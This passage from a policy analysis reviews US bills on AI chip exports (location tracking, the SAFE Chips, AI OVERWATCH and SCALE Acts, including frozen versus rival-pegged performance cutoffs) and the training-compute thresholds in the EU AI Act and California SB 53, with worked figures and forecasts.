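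That would be impossible for a feature that required new circuits. An advanced chip typically takes several years from first design to volume production. Rubin's successor should arrive around 2028. If its design takes three years, NVIDIA began work in about 2025, more than two years before the final rule would be due. A company that started a new design on the day of the final rule would not sell the chip until late 2030.

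The amendment addresses this by stating that it does not direct the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that requires physical changes to hardware. Manufacturers could therefore comply through inspections or by updating the software on existing designs. This also makes a moving cutoff easier for manufacturers to adapt to. A company whose chip unexpectedly becomes subject to the duty can add software in months, but to add a hardware feature it would have to predict the cutoff years ahead.

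Software mechanisms are less secure, since an owner who controls a chip may be able to tamper with its software. The clause about hardware covers only location mechanisms, so it might not rule out hardware that protects the software from tampering. The later assessments must examine ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost smugglers to defeat them on a large scale. The Secretary may then require better mechanisms within two years of completing an assessment. Rehman calculates that these might not arrive until about four years after the bill becomes law. For the last assessment, the two years would end in December 2033. The amendment provides for no further upgrades after that, although the basic duty has no expiry date.

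These assessments concern the quality of the mechanisms, and none has to consider whether the performance cutoff is still set at the right level. Congress would receive four reports but might not learn which chips had left the category.

The bill has also become less strict. The original version allowed 180 days for the basic duty, and the July 2025 draft extended this to a year. The committee's March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires them only as far as they are consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress. The March text also required the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location a company could not confirm, while under the June text the rule "may" include one.

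### The waiver for foreign competition

A manufacturer could lose customers if its chips carried tracking features and a foreign competitor's did not. The amendment requires the Secretary to assess every year how competitive foreign chips are with American ones. The Secretary may waive any part of the duty after determining all of the following:

- the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness
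- they are inconsistent with national security interests
- existing export-control powers have not solved the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the duty

The Secretary must notify Congress at least 30 days before using the waiver and provide a detailed quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but it required the Secretary to first try a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

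The waiver resembles the foreign availability clause in the 1979 export law and has a similar weakness. The bill does not define a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips, and officials had no workable definition of "sufficient quantity" under the 1979 law. But the 1979 clause compared products by performance, so a rival's slow computer could justify releasing only American computers that were no faster. The waiver has no such limit, so a large supply of Chinese chips comparable to the H100 could in principle support a waiver for Rubin, although the required quantitative analysis would make that harder to defend.

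### Objections from the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. The association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations have also argued that the technology needs to be validated globally before the government requires it. This is difficult to do in advance, because nobody can test the technology globally until companies have installed it on chips around the world.

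Industry groups have also warned that the requirements would hold back American chip companies. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* reproduces an NBC News report on a letter from six companies that disagree. The companies, which specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology, argued that the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive. They know the subject, but they might also gain business from a tracking requirement.

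Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, says that tracking is feasible. In May 2025 he told Reuters that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately acknowledged that the company could implement the bill's requirements. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates the MIT Technology Review article to November 12 and notes that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

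Foster also said that the company never put this in writing, so the claim rests on the memory of a legislator who supports the bill. Even if he is right, "we can do this" does not show how well the system would resist a determined smuggler. The industry association's statement is not strong evidence either, since the association said only that the requirements were "potentially" infeasible. The bill's flexibility weakens the objection further, because companies have long carried out site inspections and inventories, which do not depend on location software.

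NVIDIA's products now provide better evidence than either side's statements. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. Faisal reports that on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, and that the software could support US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that location monitoring is impractical for large, cooperative customers. It is weaker evidence that monitoring would work on smugglers, who have an incentive to disable the software or keep their chips offline.

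## Bills to freeze the US limit and a bill to reset it every year

Officials repeatedly changed which chips China could buy without changing the 4,800 TPP cutoff. Members of Congress from both parties then proposed bills that would take part of the decision away from those officials. The SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act would write performance figures into law and stop officials from changing them for around two years. The SCALE Act would have officials recalculate the limit every year based on the best chip China makes in quantity.

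### The SAFE Chips Act

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) with four colleagues on December 4, 2025. The bill would require a licence for any advanced AI chip going to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to a company headquartered there, and would order the Secretary of Commerce to deny every application.

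A chip is "advanced" if it belongs to category 3A090 or 4A090, if it closely resembles a chip that does, or if it reaches one of six limits in the bill itself. Three of these limits repeat the category's figures for TPP and performance density. The others are a memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, and a sum of the two of 5,000. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 and an interconnect bandwidth of 900, for a sum of 4,900, which is 2% below the last limit. The bill aims to cover any chip more powerful than those licensed for export at the time, according to a summary in *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025).

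The Secretary would be barred from changing the figures for 30 months after the bill became law. After that, a change would need a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, the group of departments that decides which foreign companies go on the US trade blacklist. At least 30 days before publishing the change, the Secretary would also have to brief two congressional committees on how the resulting sales would affect Chinese AI companies and China's military. The committees would not be able to veto the change.

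The freeze would stop officials from loosening the limit but not from tightening it. If they raised the cutoffs in category 3A090, the bill's own figures would still cover the same chips. If they lowered the cutoffs, the ban would immediately apply to the newly listed chips, because the bill covers whatever the category contains. Nvidia would know that it could not sell the H200 in China until mid-2029, but could not be sure that it could keep selling a slower chip there.

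Ricketts argued that the bill would let American companies keep innovating and widen the country's lead in computing power. This is the usual argument for a fixed cutoff on exports. The sponsors also presented the bill as putting President Trump's existing limits into law. Four days later, Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China, so the bill would now reverse his policy. The Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee on the day it was introduced. Much of its wording reappears in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

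### AI OVERWATCH and a freeze with no fixed start

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* on April 30, 2026. In June, Representative Brian Mast offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the House defence bill. Under both versions, officials could license "covered" chips for China after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips.

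The covered class includes chips that meet the performance thresholds in category 3A090 and chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which adds the H20. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. The 21,000 threshold comes from the January 2026 rule, and the density threshold is slightly above the H200's density of 19.4. The B200 and Rubin are therefore restricted, while the H200 and AMD's MI325X are covered but not restricted.

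Under Mast's amendment, officials cannot change these figures until 24 months after the Secretary of Commerce sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy must include a plan for winning the AI race, an estimate of China's chip production for fiscal 2026 and 2027, and an assessment of whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy.

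The amendment would also end existing licences for covered chips when it became law, and officials would have to refuse every new application within one business day until 14 days after the Secretary submitted the strategy. If the President signed the law on December 20, 2026, and the Secretary submitted the strategy six months later, licensing could resume in July 2027 and the figures could change from June 2029. An administration that favoured exports would therefore have a strong reason to finish the strategy quickly, while one that opposed them could keep both the total ban and the figures in place indefinitely by never submitting it.

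After the freeze, the limit could be changed only if the change had no adverse effect on national security. A change would also require an updated strategy, consultation with Congress at least 30 days in advance, and a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which settles disputes between departments over licences. The national security condition would make raising the limit much harder to justify than lowering it.

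The House text also lets Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. Since this normally requires the President's signature, it would seldom stop a sale that the President wanted. The notice may matter more, because officials would have to show Congress the quantity, the buyer and the analysis behind the decision before the chips were shipped.

A later version shortened the period. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that the Senate's defence bill would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. A news report reposted as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) gives the earlier period as two years. Banks's wording suggests a sunset clause, under which the ban would lapse after 18 months unless renewed. But Faisal describes a ban of "at least" 18 months, which suggests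 a freeze that would last until officials changed it. That difference matters more than the six-month reduction to a manufacturer planning its 2028 sales.

### How far the frontier moves during a freeze

If the frontier doubles every d years, a cutoff frozen for R years falls relative to it by a factor of 2^(R/d). The table applies this formula to the three freezes, using a middle estimate of d and the fastest and slowest measured rates.

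| Freeze | d = 1.2 years | d = 1.5 years | d = 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act, 30 months | 4.2 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Mast amendment, 24 months | 3.2 times | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Senate defence bill, 18 months | 2.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

If frontier TPP doubles every 1.5 years, the SAFE Chips Act's limit of 4,800 TPP would fall from 3.4% of the frontier to 1.1%. The limit of 21,000 TPP in Mast's bill would fall from 15% to 6% in the 24 months after the strategy. If the strategy took a year to write, the total wait would be three years and the limit would end at under 4%.

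Hardly any ordinary products would become subject to the rule during a freeze, because both bills exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres, however fast they are. Changes in China could matter more. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, already sells one with a TPP well above 4,800, so a frozen limit may stop American companies from selling chips slower than those their Chinese customers can buy at home.

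### What a date can do that a performance figure cannot

The AI OVERWATCH Act also restricts chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, at 4,800 TPP or more, instead of 21,000. Chips below that lower limit are still restricted if their performance density is high enough, using the same thresholds as category 3A090. Officials could license the H200, at 15,832 TPP, but would have to refuse a chip first marketed in 2027 with the same TPP.

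Under a performance limit alone, these two chips would count as equal, although the newer one would probably be better for the buyer. A company designing for a limit of 21,000 TPP in 2027 could use newer factories and faster memory, which would make the chip cheaper to buy and run. NVIDIA did something similar with the H20's memory. The date test prevents manufacturers from using later technology to improve a chip in ways the limit does not measure.

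The date test could greatly affect how much computing power Chinese buyers get per dollar. Epoch AI found that TPP per dollar has risen by an average of 49% a year. If manufacturers could keep designing new chips just below 21,000 TPP, and those chips improved at the same rate, a Chinese buyer could get 2.2 times as much computing power for the same money after two years. The date test would limit the buyer to old designs, which get cheaper only if the seller cuts the price.

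The test also tightens the rule over time without a formula or a new decision, because no chip can join the group of fast chips that officials may license, and the group shrinks as manufacturers stop making the chips in it. This resembles a sunset clause on sales whose end date depends on when NVIDIA and AMD close their old production lines.

The bill would ban a small data-centre chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2, but would let officials license an H200, which is ten times as fast. The bill does not define "first marketed for sale", so a company could argue that an H200 with new memory is still the 2023 product. If officials disagreed, even a deliberately slowed version of the H200 could be banned as a new chip.

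The date test also doesn't include memory bandwidth. A new chip with a TPP of 2,390 and a density below 3.2 would fall outside the test however fast its memory was. A successor to the H20 with much faster memory would therefore be covered but not restricted, though officials would still have to approve each sale.

A law on governance features could require a hardware feature only in chips first sold several years after the final rule. Manufacturers would then have enough time to include the feature in their designs, but every older chip would be exempt, and those chips would remain useful for years.

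### Where the rolling threshold came from

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected to the H20 decision of July 2025 for a reason that neither a freeze nor a date test addresses. In a July 18 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*, he proposed a limit slightly above current Chinese capability instead of one based on American capability. In speeches four days later, he agreed that selling chips to China earned revenue and spread American technology, but he thought the H20 was far better than anything China could have made and could help the Chinese military.

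In a second letter, sent on August 25, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called the idea a "rolling technical threshold". It rejected limits such as selling China "our fourth best chip" or one with half the performance of the leading edge. Under those rules, each new American flagship chip would raise the limit, even if Chinese factories had made no progress. Half of Rubin's TPP would be 70,000, more than five times the TPP of Huawei's leading chip.

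The letter proposed selling only chips that were marginally better than the best one China could produce "at a commercially relevant scale". Officials would measure TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and rely on an annual intelligence assessment of medium or high confidence. The same limit would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent through American cloud companies.

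Moolenaar also wanted to cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's, so that China could not get around the performance limit by buying large numbers of slower chips.

### The annual reset, step by step

Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill, the *SCALE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on April 15, 2026. It would set a rival-pegged cutoff on the following timetable.

| Step | Deadline |
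|---|---|
| Publish metrics for the hardware that China and other rivals have | 180 days after enactment |
| Report to Congress on the quantity and quality of that hardware | 90 days later |
| Set the first limit | One year after enactment |
| Set a new limit | At least once a year |

The metrics must include TPP, interconnect bandwidth and memory. The Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence would publish them and put anything too sensitive to release in a classified annex. Their report would estimate how much AI hardware each rival country has, how much its companies own abroad and how much they can rent.

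The Secretary would then identify the most capable chip designed by a company from a rival country, made in a factory in China, and produced in large enough numbers to meet at least 25% of the rivals' combined annual demand for AI hardware. Prototypes and small runs would not count. Chips that a foreign factory made for a Chinese designer would not count either, which would exclude the Huawei AI chips that use silicon from TSMC of Taiwan.

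The new limit could not exceed 110% of that chip's performance. Officials would deny every application for chips above the limit. They could also deny applications for chips below it, since the bill does not require them to approve any sale. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), existing restrictions on particular companies would still apply.

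The limit could not fall from one year to the next unless the Secretary told Congress in writing that a specific national security threat made a reduction necessary. Officials would normally refuse a licence for a chip of any speed if the sale would take the rivals' total hardware above 5% of the total in the United States. The August 2025 letter had proposed 10%.

The report is due after each "update" to the metrics, but the Secretary may not add, change or remove a metric until two years after the first report. If "update" means such a change, the second annual limit could be based on the first year's findings. The bill's statement of policy refers to an annual assessment, so the drafters probably meant officials to refresh the figures every year, but the text should make this clear.

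Either of two congressional committees could block the Secretary from later changing or removing a metric by sending a written objection. This raises a constitutional problem because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, and a single committee has an even weaker claim to that power.

### One reset with Huawei's figures

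Huawei's leading chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Huawei reports that it performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 12,800. Suppose the 910C passes the production test and the Secretary allows the full 110%.

| Measure | Ascend 910C | Limit (110%) | A100 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,800 | 14,080 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,200 | 3,520 | about 2,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
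| Interconnect bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 784 | 862 | 600 | 900 | 900 |

The H100 is 12% above the TPP limit and 4% above the interconnect limit, so officials would have to refuse it. They would also have to refuse the H200, which they may currently approve. The A100 is below all three limits. At the time of this reset, the SCALE Act would therefore be stricter than both current policy and the AI OVERWATCH Act.

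The H20 shows why it is important to use several metrics. Its TPP is less than a fifth of the 910C's, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 is above the limit. However, the SCALE Act applies only to chips in category 3A090 or its companion entries. The H20 is not in that category, so the limit would not apply to it unless the Secretary added it.

Huawei has also published a road map. The next table shows what the TPP limit would be if each chip on the road map passed the production test in turn and the Secretary always allowed 110%.

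| Huawei chip | Planned release | TPP | 110% of TPP | Effect on American chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,800 | 14,080 | H100 and H200 excluded |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 8,800 | H100 and H200 excluded |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 16,000 | 17,600 | H100 and H200 allowed |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 32,000 | 35,200 | B200 misses by 2% |

Huawei may not keep to these plans, and a chip would need time after its release to meet a quarter of national demand. If Huawei did keep to them, the limit would rise 2.5-fold between the first chip and the last, over nearly four years. The American frontier would grow about sixfold in that time if it doubled every 1.5 years. The gap between the best American chip and the best one that could be sold to China would keep growing, though more slowly than under a frozen limit.

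The 950DT has a lower TPP than the older 910C but more memory bandwidth, at 4,000 gigabytes per second, and far more interconnect bandwidth. The bill gives no method for deciding which is the "most capable". If Huawei stopped making the 910C, 110% of the best remaining chip's TPP would be 8,800, but the rule against lowering the limit would keep it at 14,080. The Secretary could not obey both clauses without finding a specific threat. The phrase "in no case" in the second clause suggests that the 14,080 limit would apply, so the limit would no longer track the chips China makes.

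### When no chip passes the production test

Officials must deny all applications if no Chinese chip reaches 25% of demand, which may be the case at first. Moolenaar's August 2025 letter cites a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei could make up to 200,000 Ascend chips that year. That would be a quarter of demand only if the rival countries together wanted no more than 800,000 AI chips.

They probably wanted more chips, at least by number. NVIDIA's H20 sales and blocked shipments totaled $7.1 billion in the quarter of the April 2025 restriction. If each chip cost $12,000, that is about 590,000 chips, or 2.4 million a year. Huawei's 200,000 chips would then be 8% of the two companies' combined total, and the result would be complete denial.

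But an Ascend 910C has 5.4 times the TPP of an H20. Measured by total TPP, Huawei's output would be about 31% of the same demand, and the chip would pass. The bill does not specify which unit to use for demand, and the choice could decide whether the limit was zero or 14,080. (The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and other Chinese designers, and buyers may have been stockpiling that quarter.)

Complete denial is also hard to reconcile with the rule against lowering the limit. Suppose the limit is 14,080 in the first year, and in the second year demand grows faster than Huawei's production, so the 910C drops to 20%. One clause would then require complete denial, which looks like a limit of zero, but another clause forbids a limit lower than the previous year's.

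Lawyers could reconcile the two clauses by treating denial as a separate rule that suspends the limit. The denial clause deals with this exact situation, and courts usually prefer a specific clause to a general one. But under that reading, no limit would be in force during the second year, so the Secretary might be free to set a new one below 14,080 in the third, which would defeat the protection against reductions. If denial instead counts as a limit of zero, the Secretary would need to identify a specific threat, and a shortage of Chinese chips would hardly qualify. A sentence stating that the old limit returns when a chip passes again would solve this.

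The rule against reductions also affects the first limit. Officials may set it at any figure up to 110%, but a limit that is too high is difficult to reverse. A careful Secretary would start well below 110% and raise the limit later, so the first years would be stricter than they would be under a 110% limit.

### Whether estimates of Chinese production are good enough

An American laboratory can establish a Chinese chip's performance fairly easily by buying one and testing it. The production test requires estimates of how many chips Chinese factories make and how many chips buyers want, which are harder to establish.

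A small error in the estimate of either output or demand could reverse the result. If analysts put output at 400,000 chips and demand at 1.5 million, the share is 27%, and American companies may sell chips up to the limit. If output is really 10% lower, the share is 24%, and they should not sell any. Estimates of Chinese computing power are rarely that precise. Epoch AI's figures for smuggled chips run from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than a fivefold range. The letter required medium or high confidence in the assessment, but the bill dropped that condition.

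The bill puts a number on production, which improves on the vague "sufficient quantity" test in the 1979 export law. But agencies could still disagree about demand, which depends on price and on which chips buyers are allowed to have. A gradual rule would be less sensitive to errors. For example, the limit could rise from 50% to 110% of the Chinese chip's performance as its share of demand rose from 10% to 40%.

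The 5% cap depends on even broader estimates, because it covers all AI hardware in the rival countries and all the AI hardware abroad that their companies can use, including rented hardware. For smuggled chips alone to stay within 5%, the United States would have needed between 5.8 million and 32 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By then, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips worldwide. Smuggled chips might therefore have reached the cap even without counting Huawei's output, legal purchases or rented capacity.

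If the cap is full, officials would presume denial for every chip, and the annual limit would rarely affect the outcome. The cap is tied to American capacity, which Moolenaar rejected as a basis for the limit on each chip. It grows as American companies install more hardware, even if nothing has changed in China.

### Whether China could influence the limit

The test applies to each chip model separately, so China's government could try to raise the limit by helping Huawei make one model in large numbers. Huawei could also prioritise a high TPP over reliability or software. Moolenaar's letter cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei chips because of technical problems, which TPP would not reflect. Since the limit does not normally fall, one year of subsidised production could raise it permanently.

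Doing this would bring China only a modest gain in performance, since a country that makes a quarter of the chips it needs gets access to American chips that are at most 10% better. The gain in quantity would be larger. If domestic chips met exactly 25% of demand and American chips met the rest, China's supply would be four times what it could make alone. Only the cap on total hardware would prevent this.

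China could also keep American chips out by spreading production over several models or hiding how many chips it makes. This is a real possibility because the government told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 in 2025, though it could do that again without manipulating an index.

American sales could disturb the index even if no one manipulated it. One of the SCALE Act's stated aims is to crowd out Chinese AI hardware in its home market. If that worked, Huawei would sell fewer chips and might cut production below 25% of demand. Officials would then have to stop all American sales, and Huawei would regain the market until one of its chips passed the test again.

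### A predictable procedure with an unpredictable result

The bill's stated aims include "business stability" through a systematic annual process. Manufacturers would know when the limit changes and how officials calculate it. NVIDIA had less information than this before the H20 letter of April 2025.

A company choosing a design in 2026 for sale in 2028 would have to guess whether the TPP limit would then be zero, 14,080 or 17,600. The limit would depend on Huawei's factories, American intelligence estimates and perhaps a classified annex. Under a frontier-pegged cutoff, NVIDIA would at least know its own plans. The SCALE Act also does not require any lead time between announcing a limit and applying it.

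The rule against reductions gives manufacturers some protection, but a chip that is legal to sell one year could still be barred from sale later if the Chinese chip failed the production test, the cap was reached or the Secretary identified a threat.

The bill also copies the January 2026 rule's cap, which limits exports of a product to half of what American customers have received. This would make it almost impossible to design a chip for the Chinese market, because a chip made only for China would have no American customers and so could not be exported. A company would need a product that many Americans still buy but that is hardly better than Huawei's best. There may be no such product, since American data centres are now buying B200s and Rubins.

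A frozen limit is harsher but easier to plan for. Faisal reports that NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200s. A company that already expects no revenue from a market loses little when a law closes that market for 18 months. It would lose more under a limit that reopened the market every few years and led it to build stock it might not be able to sell.

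### Arguments over pegging to a rival, and where the bills stand

Supporters of a rival peg argue that refusing to sell a chip achieves little if China can make an equally good one, while selling it brings in money for American research and keeps Chinese developers using American software. This argument is strongest when China has plenty of such chips. With only 200,000 a year, China doesn't have enough, so each imported chip adds to its total computing power even if it is no better than a local one. The 25% test reduces this problem but still lets sales begin when as much as three quarters of demand is unmet.

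Some doubted the claim about dependence from the start. Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await 'diffusion rule' successor* (2025) reported that a technology group praised the idea but security advocates renewed their calls for strict bans. One critic thought it unlikely that the United States could create a lasting dependence that China "desperately wants to avoid". China's instruction not to buy the H20 supports that view. The complete ban that critics prefer also has a drawback, since it gives Huawei the whole Chinese market.

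A cutoff pegged to rivals' chips would suit a rule on governance features even less well, because location checks on a chip remain useful after Huawei can make a comparable one.

Supporters of AI OVERWATCH want a firm ban on the best chips. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, argues that American chips must never power US adversaries' AI systems. It also points to the bill's faster route for exports to allies, which would let approved American companies send chips they still own to most countries without a licence. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the Senate's decision to include the three chip bills a major step forward (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*).

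The chip industry has opposed these measures. In *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften them. In November, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave them out of the defence bill to avoid harming American chipmakers. Chow reports that Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains.

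Political support grew that month, after reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang disputes that the person worked for China. Lawmakers and advocates quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) thought the news made legislation more likely. House Speaker Mike Johnson later described a growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

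AI OVERWATCH is now the closest of these bills to becoming law. Congressional leaders have agreed to put it and two other chip bills in the final defence bill, with a ban of at least 18 months and new language on remote access to chips in foreign data centres. The SCALE Act is not one of the three. Moolenaar introduced it in April, and the House referred it to the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees.

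## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Some laws regulate AI models instead of chips, and which models they cover depends on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. Both cutoffs are fixed, but each law has a procedure for updating its number.

An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

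The compute used in the largest training runs grows much faster than chip performance because developers also buy more chips. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, a May 2025 forecast by Epoch AI, assumes growth of 4.6 times a year. Spending on the largest cluster accounts for roughly a threefold increase each year in that forecast, and better chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Training-compute thresholds therefore go out of date mostly because AI budgets grow, but larger budgets don't make a chip cutoff outdated.

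If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a fixed threshold falls by a factor of 125 relative to the frontier in three years. A fixed chip cutoff falls by a factor of about four in the same period. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations was about half of the estimated training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It is 2% of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is 20% of the Grok 4 estimate.

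### The European threshold

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The threshold is less rigid than a chip cutoff. The provider of a model above it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission's published questions and answers list the grounds for designation, which include the model's tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

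Under the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. But the Act sets no date for a review, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary. The power to amend lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. If the power lapsed, the threshold would stay at 10^25 unless new legislation changed it, whereas a sunset clause would make the threshold itself expire.

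The Commission says the threshold would be updated so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. A frontier-pegged cutoff has the same aim, but the Act uses a fixed number that officials have to change by hand.

The European Commission has been slow to update the AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory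 threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended other parts of the Act in July. Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 in September, and it appears not to have changed by early December.

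Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt most of the models it now covers. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, gives numerical estimates for 25 models, and 23 of those are below 10^26. Two of the 23 are from Mistral, the leading French developer, which may help explain France's position. The new threshold would also become outdated quickly. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would offset the tenfold increase in about 17 months, and the wait for objections could take up to six of those months.

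### California's yearly recommendation

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which the law firm ZwillGen describes as models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish safety information about these models and report serious incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

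The revenue test limits the damage from an ageing threshold. If a start-up trains a model above 10^26 operations in 2029, when such runs are routine, it will face only the lighter duties. The data-centre exclusion in the chip rules has a similar effect.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, whether and how to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change the compute threshold (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

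The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favour a fixed number. A developer can calculate in advance whether a planned run will pass 10^26, but it may not know how large a competitor's latest run was.

California had not changed its threshold by early December 2026, and the department's first recommendation was due within a month. Even if the legislature acted on the department's advice every year, the threshold as a share of frontier training compute would fall to a fifth of its intended level between changes. The legislature also warned in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. That would be a reason to keep the threshold where it is, or even lower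 it, as more developers reach it.

### How many models a threshold will cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated how quickly the number of covered models will grow. They first projected how much computing power developers will devote to training each year. They then divided that total among models of different sizes, using the pattern of earlier years, and counted the models above each threshold. They varied the uncertain inputs to produce ranges and checked the method against the models of 2020 to 2023.

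The main assumption is that developers will keep dividing their computing power in roughly the same way, with a few very large training runs and many smaller ones. If they put a larger share into a handful of very large runs, fewer models would pass a fixed threshold for the same total computing power.

| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
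| More than 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run to date | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The first two rows are 90% ranges. The third gives the lowest and highest median forecasts for each year, so its narrower range does not mean the forecast is precise.

Kumar and Manning expect more models to cross the fixed thresholds each year than the year before. As a simplified example, suppose the largest run grows fivefold every year. Each year, developers train 5 models within a factor of five of the largest run, then 10, 15 and 20 models in the next three factors of five down. A fixed threshold that starts at a fifth of the largest run would cover 5 of the models trained in the first year, 15 in the second, 30 in the third and 50 in the fourth.

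| Year | Fixed threshold as a share of the largest run | New models above it | Total so far | New models above a threshold pegged at one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/25 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/125 | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| 4 | 1/625 | 50 | 100 | 5 |

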